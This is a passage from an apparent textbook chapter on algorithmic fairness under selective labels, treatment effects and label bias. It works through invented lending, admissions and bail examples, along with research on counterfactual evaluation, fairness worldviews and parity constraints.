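A college has no first-year grades for the applicants it rejected. Similarly, a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn whether the defendants a judge detained would have returned for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. It also occurs in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

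*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing labels that exist but are hidden from those that never exist. An untested patient either has a disease or does not, and a later test might find it. An applicant who was denied a loan has nothing to repay, so there is no repayment outcome to find.

Decisions can also change the outcomes that do get recorded. In a well-known case, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors had treated them more intensively. A model trained on such hospital records would rate asthma patients as low-risk, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would endanger them.

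### Counterfactual outcomes

In both situations the analyst wants a counterfactual outcome Y(d), the outcome that would follow if the decision D were d. The bank wants Y(lend) for every applicant, and the hospital wants Y(ordinary care) for every patient. Guerdan and colleagues point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that the right d depends on the purpose. The relevant risk for an opportunity such as a loan is what happens if the person gets it, while for help such as tutoring it is what happens if the person does not get it.

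These counterfactuals change the decision, whereas those of Kusner and colleagues change the person's race or sex. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that counterfactuals that change such traits would be inappropriate in child protection, where screeners need to know a child's actual risk, not the risk the child would have faced if they were of another race.

Three assumptions allow an analyst to estimate Y(d) from past records.

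- Consistency: the recorded outcome of anyone who received decision d is their Y(d), and decisions about other people do not affect it.
- Exchangeability, also called ignorability: among people with the same recorded features X, those who received d and those who did not have the same distribution of Y(d).
- Positivity: people with every combination of features had some chance of receiving d.

If exchangeability holds, then P(Y(d) = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = d), and the right-hand side contains only recorded quantities. Analysts cannot confirm exchangeability from the data, because they would need the missing outcomes.

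### A loan model that looks fair among approved applicants

Suppose a bank tests a new model on its past loans to two groups. In both groups, 80% of applicants would repay, whether their credit history is long or short. Among applicants who would repay, the model marks 90% of those with long histories as safe, but only 40% of those with short histories. Among those who would default, it marks 30% and 10% as safe, respectively. The rates for each history length are the same in both groups, but group 2 has more applicants with short histories, and loan officers used to reject most of them.

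| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a long history | 80% | 50% |
| Past approval rate, long history | 80% | 80% |
| Past approval rate, short history | 80% | 20% |
| Approved applicants with a long history | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate, approved applicants | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate, all applicants | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate, approved applicants | 0.26 | 0.26 |
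| False positive rate, all applicants | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly among approved applicants, but among all applicants it would turn away 35% of the good borrowers in group 2 and 20% of those in group 1. Most of the people the model serves badly are missing from the data because the officers had already rejected them.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Treatment effects can make a fair model look unfair. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every tutored pupil passes. If 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without help, and 20 of those 40 boys get a tutor, then 80 boys pass. The model had flagged 20 of them,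 a false positive rate of 25%. The rate for girls is zero. The 20 flagged boys who passed count as errors in the audit, although the model correctly predicted that they would fail without a tutor.

Lenders similarly influence repayment through the interest rates they set. If a bank charges one group higher rates, more people in that group may default, and the bank's records will then seem to justify lending to fewer of them. Fawkes and colleagues found that policies of this kind affected outcomes in 85% of the benchmark datasets they reviewed, and that 85% had selection problems. About 60% had both problems and a proxy label.

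### Guerdan's causal framework

The framework in *Ground(less) Truth* puts these problems into one causal diagram. Recorded features X and unrecorded information Z, such as how ill a patient looks, both influence the decision D. The decision can influence the true outcome Y* and the proxy label Y. X and Z are related to both outcomes, and a measurement model links Y* to Y. The diagram yields five sources of error:

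- Outcome measurement error: another name for label bias.
- Intervention effects: D changes Y* or Y.
- Selective labels: the outcome is visible under only one of the possible decisions.
- Selection bias: X or Z influenced D, so the people with labels are unrepresentative.
- Confounding: Z influenced both D and the outcome.

When the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutrients in a meal, only measurement error arises. In such tasks, a person who has information the model lacks can improve on its answer. When the decision does affect the outcome, such unrecorded information prevents a full correction. Research on people working with algorithms has mostly avoided this harder situation. In 66 of the 72 experiments that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, researchers assumed no measurement error, no unrecorded information and no effect of decisions on outcomes.

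Which combinations an analyst can correct depends mainly on Z.

| Problems present | Can the analyst recover the outcome under decision d? | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and intervention effects | Yes | Outcomes of people who received d, and every feature that influenced both the decision and the outcome |
| The same, with measurement error | Yes | Also the label's error rates under d |
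| Selection and intervention effects, with confounding | Not from ordinary records | Randomised decisions; otherwise partial answers |
| All five | Not from ordinary records | Randomised decisions and the label's error rates; otherwise ranges |

The second row comes from a companion paper. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, let the label's errors depend on the decision. If α_d is the label's false positive rate under decision d and β_d its false negative rate, then

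P(Y*(d) = 1 | X) = (P(Y(d) = 1 | X) − α_d) / (1 − α_d − β_d).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, a recorded risk of 0.4 implies a true risk of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

A proxy's error rates can differ greatly depending on the decision made. When the researchers reanalysed medical cost as a proxy for health need, the false positive rate was 0.37 among patients outside the care program and 0.64 among those enrolled. The false negative rates were 0.39 and 0.13, respectively. An enrolled patient without great need was therefore slightly more likely to count as high-cost (64%) than an unenrolled patient with great need (61%). The researchers think closer supervision raised enrolled patients' costs. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because the hospital chose patients partly by their predicted cost.

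In simulated data where the label missed 40% of true cases, a model that corrected for neither treatment nor label error was 54% accurate. Correcting for treatment alone gave 51%, and correcting for both gave 74%, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true outcomes. The 74% result required the exact error rates, and accuracy fell to 69% when the rates were estimated.

To estimate two error rates, an analyst needs two outside facts, which the paper calls anchors. An anchor might be the true share of people with a disease, the fact that some patients have no risk of it, or the fact that some are certain to have it. A wrong anchor distorts the estimates. In data from an Oregon health insurance experiment, the highest estimated risk of a new chronic condition was about 0.85. An analyst who assumed that somebody's risk was 1 would have concluded that even perfect labels missed 15% of cases.

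### Reweighting

If exchangeability and positivity hold, the analyst can weight each labelled person by one divided by their probability of getting a label. In the loan example, an approved applicant from group 2 with a short history had a 20% chance of approval and counts five times, while one with a long history had an 80% chance and counts 1.25 times. The weights restore the original mix of applicants, and the estimated true positive rate for group 2 becomes 0.65, which is the correct value.

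Coston and colleagues combined weights with predictions in a "doubly robust" estimate. For each person it is

ŝ(X) + [1(D = d) / P(D = d | X)] × (Y − ŝ(X)),

where ŝ(X) is the predicted outcome under d, and 1(D = d) is 1 for people who received d and 0 for everyone else. The average is right if either the model of outcomes or the model of past decisions is right.

Researchers tested doubly robust evaluation on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The aim was to predict whether there would be another call about a family within six months if the agency did not investigate. A standard model ignored the effect of past investigations, while a counterfactual model learned only from families the agency had not investigated. Judged by recorded outcomes, the standard model was better, and the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race. The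 doubly robust estimates reversed both findings. The agency had investigated Black families more often, and the investigations had reduced their recorded risk.

As a further check, the researchers looked at children whom social workers later removed from home. If the agency investigated half of all calls, the counterfactual model would have selected 73% of these cases and the standard model only about 50%. This supports the correction, but removal is also a decision by the agency. If social workers removed children from one group too readily, a model that rated that group's risk too high would score well on this check.

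Reweighting fails when decision-makers used information that nobody recorded. If loan officers interviewed applicants with short histories and picked out the reliable ones, those they rejected would repay less often than those they approved. Suppose only half of the rejected applicants with short histories in group 2 would repay, and the model still marks 40% of those repayers as safe. The true positive rate for the group is then 0.69 instead of 0.65. This error is small, but it can't be detected from the approved loans.

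De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when decisions depended only on recorded information. If officers rejected everyone of a certain kind, nobody in that group has an observed outcome to reweight. They propose learning from the experts' own decisions where the experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts agree because the answer is obvious, but does harm if they share a prejudice.

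### Lenient and strict decision-makers

When cases are assigned to judges at random, analysts can use differences in leniency to recover some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which starts from the cases of the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 180 miss their trial. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 700, of whom 120 miss theirs. To test an algorithm at the stricter release rate, the analyst takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and has the algorithm detain the 200 it considers riskiest. If 90 of those 200 missed their trial, then 90 of the remaining 700 did too. The algorithm therefore does better than the strict judge, with 90 missed trials instead of 120, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

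The method works even when judges use unrecorded information, but it requires cases to be randomly assigned to judges. It also cannot show what the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained would have done if released, and an algorithm might have released some of them. For a fairness audit, the judge has to be lenient toward both groups. If this judge released 95% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants, the audit would be missing outcomes for a much larger share of Black defendants. In a small court, the most lenient judge may have heard too few cases to compare groups.

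### Randomising decisions or advice

The most direct remedy is to make some decisions by lottery. The bank could lend to a random 100 of every 500 group 2 applicants it would otherwise reject. About 80 would repay and 20 would default. The 80 repayments would be enough to estimate the model's true positive rate among rejected applicants at 0.50, give or take 0.11. A court could hardly use a lottery to decide which defendants to release.

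The Oregon experiment used a lottery to give people the chance to enrol in public health insurance. Guerdan and colleagues used a sample of 6,189 winners and 6,805 others. Winning raised the share of people with a newly diagnosed chronic condition by about 1.5 percentage points, probably because insurance helped doctors find existing illness. A lottery therefore removes selection but not measurement error. Only about 30% of the winners enrolled, so a simple comparison of winners with the others measures the effect of the offer rather than of the insurance.

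Researchers who cannot randomise a decision may still be able to randomise the advice given to the decision-maker. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk instrument, in a randomly selected subset of cases. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signature. The three outcomes were a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime.

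Random assignment gives both sets of cases the same share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. The judge either releases such a person, which is visible, or demands unnecessary bail, which is not. So if advice leads the judge to release two more of them in every 100 cases, it must also prevent two unnecessary bail decisions. In general,

change in false positives = −(change in true negatives).

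In interim data, the advice raised the judge's rate of agreement with the instrument from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases, but it did not significantly improve accuracy, either overall or for white or non-white arrestees. The method assumes that the advice affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, which would be untrue if the judge told arrestees about the advice.

The design identifies changes in the number of errors but not the false positive rate, because nobody knows how many people on cash bail would have behaved well. The trial therefore cannot show whether the judge satisfied equalised odds.

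### Bounds

Worst-case bounds, like those for hidden offenders, need no assumptions about the missing outcomes. In the loan example, the true positive rate is highest if all the rejected applicants the model marks safe would have repaid and all the others would have defaulted. It is lowest if the reverse is true. The rate is therefore between 0.73 and 0.84 in group 1 and between 0.47 and 0.87 in group 2. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which group has the higher rate. The range is wider for group 2 because the officers rejected half of its applicants, compared with a fifth of group 1.

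Bounds are narrower when the existing decisions reveal most of the relevant outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the Public Safety Assessment would have done without a judge. In the 943 cases decided without advice, the instrument was harsher than the judge in 195. The judge had released those people, so their outcomes were available. It was more lenient in only 89 cases, or 9.4%, and these were the unknown ones. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives a simple formula for the width of the bounds on the difference in error:

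width = (1 + c) × P(the human refuses and the algorithm would accept),

where c is the cost of a wrong refusal relative to a wrong acceptance. With c = 1, the width is 2 × 9.4, or about 19 percentage points. Using both arms of the trial narrows it, and D’Amour shows that this gives tighter bounds than relying on the most lenient decision-maker alone. The bounds were tight enough to establish that the instrument alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge. For violent crime, it also made more errors overall.

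Later work extends bounds to the choice between models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy. If past decision-makers used unrecorded information, these combinations can be determined only to within a range. Determining them exactly again requires exchangeability and positivity. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows the range with assumptions that use recorded features, but the narrower range is only as credible as those assumptions.

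### Expert guesses about what would have happened

Sometimes neither a lottery nor a lenient decision-maker is available. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient who seems unlikely to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them (57%), the outcome under continued treatment was unknown because doctors had limited treatment or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened.

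A common shortcut is to label all these patients as unable to recover. A model trained this way mostly learns to predict when doctors will stop treatment. Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts per patient, who read a case summary and judged the chance of recovery with continued treatment. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for those whose outcomes were unknown. Training a model to match the experts more closely generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

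An evaluation that used only known outcomes would have missed these differences in the patients for whom a prediction matters most. However, the experts' guesses are still opinions. If doctors in general are too pessimistic about one group of patients, they will withdraw treatment from that group too early, and the experts, who are also doctors, may then judge that those patients would have died anyway.

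## Assumptions about group differences that the data cannot settle

A gap between two groups' average test scores can come from a difference in ability, a biased test or both. Even latent variable models and error bounds cannot separate these explanations without an assumption from outside the data. Friedler and colleagues call such an assumption a worldview and prove that the fairness guarantees a college can offer depend on which worldview is true.

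### Construct, observed and decision spaces

Friedler and colleagues describe a decision as passing through three "spaces", each with a distance that measures how alike two of its members are.

- The construct space contains people as they really are, in the respects that matter for the decision. Applicants of nearly equal ability are close together.
- The observed space contains the same people as the college measures them, for example by test scores.
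- The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission and rejection, or a rating.

Measurement maps people from the construct space to the observed space, and a model maps them from there to decisions. Either step can change how far apart two people are.

Distortion is the largest change in distance between any two people. If two applicants differ by 20 points in ability but 50 in score, the test has changed the distance between them by 30, so its distortion is at least 30. Formally, the distortion of a mapping f is the smallest ρ for which

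|d(p, q) − d(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ

for every pair of people p and q, where d is the distance in the relevant space.

Group skew measures whether a step moves whole groups relative to each other. The distance between two groups is how far the members of one would have to move, on average, for its distribution to match the other's. If the distributions have the same shape, this is the gap between their averages. A test that takes 30 points off everyone's score changes no distances. A test that takes 30 points off group 2 alone leaves the distances within each group as they were but moves the groups apart. Group skew is the ratio

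change in distances between groups / change in distances within groups.

In this example the denominator would be zero, so Friedler and colleagues first shift every point by a small random amount.

They then give technical meanings to some ordinary words. A process is "fair" if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. It is "non-discriminatory" if there is little group skew between the construct space and the decisions. "Structural bias" is group skew in the measurement step, which is a form of differential error.

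### Two worldviews and what they guarantee

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that measurement causes little distortion, so differences in scores reflect real differences between applicants. "We're all equal" is the assumption that every group has nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so a gap in scores must come from the measurement. Both assumptions can be false, as when a test exaggerates a real gap, but they can both be true only if the scores show almost no gap.

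Under the assumption that what you see is what you get, a college can guarantee similar decisions for similar people if its decisions are graded and its model adds little distortion. The proof adds up the distortions. Suppose two applicants differ by 5 points in ability, the test changes the gap between them by at most 10 points, and the college's rating changes it by at most 2 more. Their scores are then at most 15 points apart and their ratings at most 17.

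Yes-or-no decisions break this guarantee, even with a perfect test. If the college admits only some applicants, there must be a boundary, and two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it. With a cutoff of 600, an applicant who scores 601 gets in and one who scores 599 does not. This requires some applicants to be near the boundary, which is almost certain in a large pool. A lottery could restore the guarantee. If the chance of admission rose steadily from zero at a score of 550 to 100% at 650, these two applicants would have chances of 51% and 49%.

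If two groups are equal in the construct space, equal outcomes for the groups guarantee non-discrimination. When the groups are close together both in the construct space and in their outcomes, the distance between them cannot have changed much, even if the test was badly biased. However, the guarantee covers only groups. Group skew ignores where individuals fall within each group, so, like demographic parity, it would miss a college that chose carefully from one group and at random from the other.

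### When parity disadvantages the abler group

In an invented example, groups 1 and 2 each have 1,000 applicants. Ability averages 550 in group 1 and 500 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 100 in both. The test has no random error but understates the ability of everyone in group 2 by 50 points, so the average scores are 550 and 450. The college has 468 places.

| Rule | Admitted, group 1 | Admitted, group 2 | Lowest ability admitted, group 1 | Lowest ability admitted, group 2 |
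|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ability (unobservable) | 309 | 159 | 600 | 600 |
| Highest scores | 375 | 93 | 582 | 632 |
| Equal selection rates | 234 | 234 | 623 | 573 |

Group 2 loses 66 places when the college selects by score. Group 1 loses 75 places when the college equalizes selection rates, because it rejects 75 members of group 1 with abilities between 600 and 623 and admits 75 less able members of group 2. This discriminates against group 1 under Friedler and colleagues' definition.

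The college could not have detected the problem from the scores, which would look the same whether the groups had equal ability or the test was accurate. Equal selection rates would pick exactly the right people in the first case, and a single cutoff would do so in the second.

A third rule does better than either. If the college adds 50 points to every score in group 2 and then applies one cutoff, it admits the 468 most able applicants. Friedler and colleagues treat rules about similar individuals and rules about group outcomes as belonging to different worldviews. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real conflict is between the worldviews, and that each kind of rule can be adapted to either one. If admissions staff believe that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points, they can treat an applicant from that group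 who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from another group who scored 1600. That rule compares individuals, but it assumes that the scores are biased. The college cannot determine from the scores alone how many points to add.

### Disparity amplification

Friedler and colleagues' definitions are hard to apply to a real classifier. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, propose a simpler criterion, that a model should not produce a larger gap between groups than exists in the true outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, the condition is

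|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)| ≤ |P(Y* = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y* = 1 | A = 2)|.

A model that breaks this condition exhibits disparity amplification. In the admissions example, let Y* = 1 mean an ability of at least 600, which is true of 30.9% of group 1 and 15.9% of group 2, a true gap of 15 percentage points. Selecting by score produces a gap of 28 points, so it amplifies the disparity.

Yeom and Tschantz intend the criterion to expose some bad models, and passing it does not show that a model is good. Suppose half of each group would succeed. A model that was right about everyone in group 1 and wrong about everyone in group 2 would still select half of each group and pass. The criterion also does not consider which group a model favors, so the college in the example would pass if it favored group 2 by 15 points, even though group 1 is more able.

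Nobody can compute the right-hand side without knowing Y*, but the criterion is useful for working out which metric suits which worldview. Yeom and Tschantz match a metric to a worldview if, under that worldview, every model that satisfies the metric avoids amplification and a perfect model would satisfy the metric.

Demographic parity suits "we're all equal". It makes the gap in selection zero, which rules out amplification, and a perfect model would select equal groups at equal rates. If the groups in fact differ, parity limits accuracy. A model with one selection rate cannot match two different base rates, and its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is at most

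1 − (true gap)/2.

With a gap of 15 points, the limit is 92.5%. The equal-rates rule in the admissions example reaches this limit, with 75 errors per 1,000 applicants in each group.

Equalised odds suits the "what you see is what you get" assumption. If every group has the same true and false positive rates, a group with base rate p has the selection rate FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p. The gap in selection rates is therefore (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, and cannot be larger than the gap in base rates. For example, with a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.20, and base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the selection rates differ by 0.18 and the base rates by 0.30. These rates are all calculated from the recorded outcome Y. If the groups were equal in the true outcome Y* and the record was biased, there would be no difference in Y* to justify the 0.18 gap in selection rates.

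Predictive parity does not prevent amplification under either worldview. Suppose that, with the same base rates, a model predicts success for 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 2. It can still satisfy predictive parity if, in both groups, 60.3% of the people predicted to succeed do so, along with 29.7% of the rest. Its selection rates then differ by 98 percentage points, although the base rates differ by only 30.

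| Metric | If the groups are equal but the record is not accurate | If the record is accurate but the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Suitable | Avoids amplification but rules out a perfect model |
| Equalised odds | Allows amplification | Suitable |
| Predictive parity | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |

Yeom and Tschantz treat this as a reason to prefer equalised odds to predictive parity, but it is one only for people who care more about avoiding amplification than about a prediction meaning the same thing in every group.

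Binns pairs the metrics with assumptions differently, associating equal false positive rates with the belief that disparities come from unjust structures. Both pairings can be right, depending on where the bias is. If a test underrates a group but the grades used as Y are accurate, checking for equalised odds will reveal the harm the test does. If the grades are biased too, the check will reproduce their bias, and Yeom and Tschantz's pairing is the safer guide.

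### Positions between the extremes

Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unlikely to be true in practice, so they add a family of intermediate ones. In these, the true gap is a fraction α of the recorded gap, where α is between 0 and 1. The matching test requires

gap in Ŷ ≤ α × gap in Y.

Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity. Setting it to 1 allows any gap up to the recorded one, which is a weaker requirement than equalised odds.

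In the admissions example, 30.9% of group 1 and 6.7% of group 2 score at least 600, a recorded gap of 24.2 points. The true gap is 15 points, so α is 0.62. The college would lose accuracy if it set α too low and could amplify the disparity if it set α too high. Yeom and Tschantz propose that people choose α through "social research and public dialogue".

For a numerical construct, such as ability in points, Yeom and Tschantz also make the permitted gap in selection rates depend on how much the model uses the construct. The gap must not exceed the distance between the groups on the construct multiplied by the steepest rate at which the chance of selection rises with it. Suppose a college runs a lottery in which each extra point of ability adds at most 0.1 percentage points to an applicant's chance. A difference of 50 points in average ability then justifies a gap of at most 5 percentage points.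 With a sharp cutoff, the chance jumps from 0 to 100%, so the steepest rate is infinite and the condition permits any gap. Yeom and Tschantz suggest rescaling the construct to avoid this.

### Equal in fact or treated as equal

"We're all equal" can be a factual claim about the world or a moral decision about how to treat people. In the moral version, the college treats the groups as equal even if they differ, because the difference comes from circumstances that applicants did not control. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same. They take from the economist John Roemer the idea that the choice depends on when society should stop equalizing opportunity and start holding people responsible for their own efforts.

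Binns's example of a bank shows why the two versions should be kept separate. Suppose the records show that women repaid loans less often than men. Perhaps clerks gave men more time to pay, in which case women are as reliable as men and the records are wrong. Or perhaps more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses, in which case the records are right and the cause may be unjust. Equal lending would cost the bank nothing extra in the first case, but in the second it would lead to more defaults, which also hurt the women who default.

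Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, add a fourth space, the potential space, to tell these situations apart. It contains what people could become, while the construct space contains the abilities they have developed by the time of the decision. "Life's bias" is whatever makes groups diverge between the two spaces, such as unequal schools. Measurement bias arises later, when those abilities are recorded.

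| Belief | Cause of a gap in scores |
|---|---|
| Groups have equal ability now | Measurement bias |
| Groups have equal potential but unequal ability now | Life's bias, possibly with measurement bias |
| Groups have unequal potential | Any of these causes as well as potential |

Whether a college should correct for life's bias depends on what people should be held responsible for. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are just only if they result from people's own choices. They will find it hard to justify a gap between groups of equal potential, because something must have led one group to choose differently. John Rawls's theory allows inequalities that reflect natural talent and motivation if the class people are born into does not influence them and institutions do the most they can for the worst off. Others think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children,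 even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises test scores.

These views suggest the rule that selection rates should be equal if groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust circumstances have separated them. Hertweck and colleagues reject even this rule and give two counterexamples.

In one hypothetical case, poverty caused by discrimination forces many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so without treatment more of their children would be born with a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes migraines in the child, and a perfect test shows who needs it. The groups have equal potential and the cause is plainly unjust, yet equal treatment rates would either deny treatment to a child who needs it or give a healthy child migraines. Nobody would have reason to object to treatment decisions that followed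 the test.

In the other example, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in scattered suburbs. Sending drones where they save the most people gives the city group ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness calls for more equal chances, even if no injustice led the groups to live where they do. They would balance this against the number of lives saved.

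The disorder example is convincing because the treatment benefits only those who need it. The flood example is weaker, as the paper acknowledges. If everyone deserves an equal chance of rescue, the people with a complaint are the suburban residents, whichever group they belong to. Rescuing more city residents from the mostly suburban group would equalise the group rates without helping anyone in the suburbs.

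### Fairness as a contested construct

Some disputes would remain even if everyone knew the true outcome. Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is also an unobservable construct, and that it is "essentially contested", meaning people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Fairness metrics are attempts to measure this construct. Two analysts who choose different metrics may disagree about what fairness is, or only about how to measure it.

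Jacobs and Wallach place the argument over COMPAS, a criminal risk score, in the latter category. ProPublica objected to the score's unequal error rates, while ProPublica's critics pointed to its equal predictive values, and each side could accept all of the other's figures. Jacobs and Wallach object that experts who conduct such an argument in mathematics hide a choice about values from the people the score affects.

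People also disagree about which individuals are similar, so comparing similar individuals does not avoid the problem. Dwork and colleagues, who introduced this approach to fairness, suggested using the best available measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society". Jacobs and Wallach reply that this suggestion hides the difficulty of reaching and testing such an agreement.

The validity checks for other constructs also apply to fairness metrics. A court could equalise its error rates while giving defendants no way to see or challenge their scores. Someone who thinks fairness includes a fair procedure would say equal error rates lack content validity as a measure of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach also cite four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity, and comparisons of rates could capture at most one or two of them.

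Yeom and Tschantz give a different explanation, which is that people who share a goal can choose different metrics because they disagree about how accurate the records are. Both explanations can be right in the same dispute. One way to tell them apart is to ask each side whether perfect data on offending would change its mind. If it would, the disagreement is at least partly about facts.

### Are worldviews too coarse?

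Most real problems need more than two worldviews. Intermediate values of α help, and so does the distinction between potential and ability, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still uses. But α cannot represent cases where the record understates a gap between groups. Binns mentions this possibility and the opposite one, that a group with lower scores is actually more qualified.

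Using a single label for an assumption can also make a change of construct hard to notice. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) consider models that identify students who need help. They accept that grading is biased but still adopt "what you see is what you get", because a student's final average follows from earlier grades, whatever produced them. This is true if the construct is the final average. But they also describe the construct space as containing the grades that students would have received without discrimination, which biased grades do not accurately record.

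Their other argument for equalised odds is better. Only struggling students benefit from being flagged, so a correct prediction is the best result for everyone. A perfect model would satisfy equalised odds, but it would violate demographic parity if one group needed more help. As with the treatment for the congenital disorder, the argument depends on who benefits from a positive decision and does not assume that the groups are equal. It does require an accurate label, because biased grades could still direct help to the wrong students.

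### Evidence that bears on a worldview

The data used to train a model cannot show which worldview is correct, but other data can make some worldviews much less plausible. Zilka and colleagues used national surveys to estimate how many offences go unrecorded, which is directly relevant to α. Suppose the record shows more drug offending by Black people. If police miss more drug offences by white people, the real gap is narrower than the recorded one, and α is below 1. For robbery and assault, Fogliato and colleagues found generally lower arrest rates for Black offenders. If the same is true of people as well as incidents, a record showing more of those crimes by Black people would understate the gap, and α would be above 1. A court that adopted one worldview for all arrests would ignore this difference between types of crime.

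Such evidence also needs assumptions, and the results can reverse depending on which cases are included. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Lantz and Wenger, who found that police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black. But when Lantz and Wenger looked only at crimes that Black and white people had committed together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparing people involved in the same incident removes many differences between incidents, but joint offences may not be typical of violent crime.

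An analyst can therefore treat a factual worldview as a hypothesis about one record in one place, and report how the audit's results change across the values of α that the evidence allows. A moral worldview needs a different kind of defence, because evidence alone can't settle it. A survey could show how much a bad school lowers its pupils' scores, but people would still have to decide whether a college should hold those scores against the pupils.

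## What changes to the model, the labels or the data can repair

Where a better label exists, as it did for health need, switching to it is the most direct repair. An analyst who has to train a model on a biased label can try to undo the bias by restricting the model's decisions, correcting the labels, leaving out a feature or collecting more data. Each of these repairs depends on an assumption about the errors in the label.

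### Parity constraints

A parity constraint makes the training procedure choose the most accurate model among those that satisfy a fairness metric. When the labels are accurate, the constraint can reduce accuracy but not improve it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that it can improve accuracy when the labels are biased.

In an invented example, a company trains a model on managers' past ratings of applicants as suitable or unsuitable. Half the applicants in each of two groups have strong résumés. Of these, 90% are suitable, compared with 10% of the rest. The managers rated group 1 correctly but rated a random half of the suitable applicants in group 2 as unsuitable.

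The best rule is to accept everyone with a strong résumé and reject everyone else, which misclassifies 10% of applicants in each group. But in group 2, only 45% of applicants with strong résumés are rated suitable, so a model that minimises errors against the ratings will reject everyone in that group. Measured against the ratings, the model's error rate for group 2 is 25%, compared with 30% for the best rule, but its true error rate is 50%.

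Suppose the company requires equal true positive rates, a constraint called equal opportunity. Rejecting everyone in group 2 gives that group a rate of zero, so the model would have to reject everyone in group 1 too, where the labels are accurate and doing so would add many recorded errors. If group 1 makes up more than a ninth of applicants, the best rule has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies the constraint, so training will produce it.

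Other constraints can rule out the best rule. The table shows its measured rates under two kinds of error.

| The best rule, as measured | Group 1, accurate data | Group 2, half of suitable applicants rated unsuitable | Group 2, half of suitable applicants missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

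The best rule violates equalised odds when managers mislabel suitable applicants, and it violates demographic parity when suitable applicants are missing. It satisfies equal opportunity in both cases.

Blum and Stangl's proof assumes that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, with its errors spread evenly. It also requires that the labels are not too noisy, the accurately labelled group is large enough, and the data is unlimited. Finally, it assumes that the model can use group membership, which the law often restricts.

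The assumption of equal groups matters most. If only 20% of group 2 had strong résumés, the best rule would have a true positive rate of 0.69 in group 2 and 0.90 in group 1. It would then violate equal opportunity even if every label were correct. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates are unrealistic in some settings, but they point to offences for which police arrest groups at very different rates although the groups commit them at similar rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions, but the best classifier must still be fair before any constraint is applied.

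### Which constraints survive which errors

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines whether a lender's cutoff scores, chosen from biased data to satisfy a parity constraint, will still satisfy that constraint on accurate data. The lender accepts everyone who scores above the cutoff, which may differ by group.

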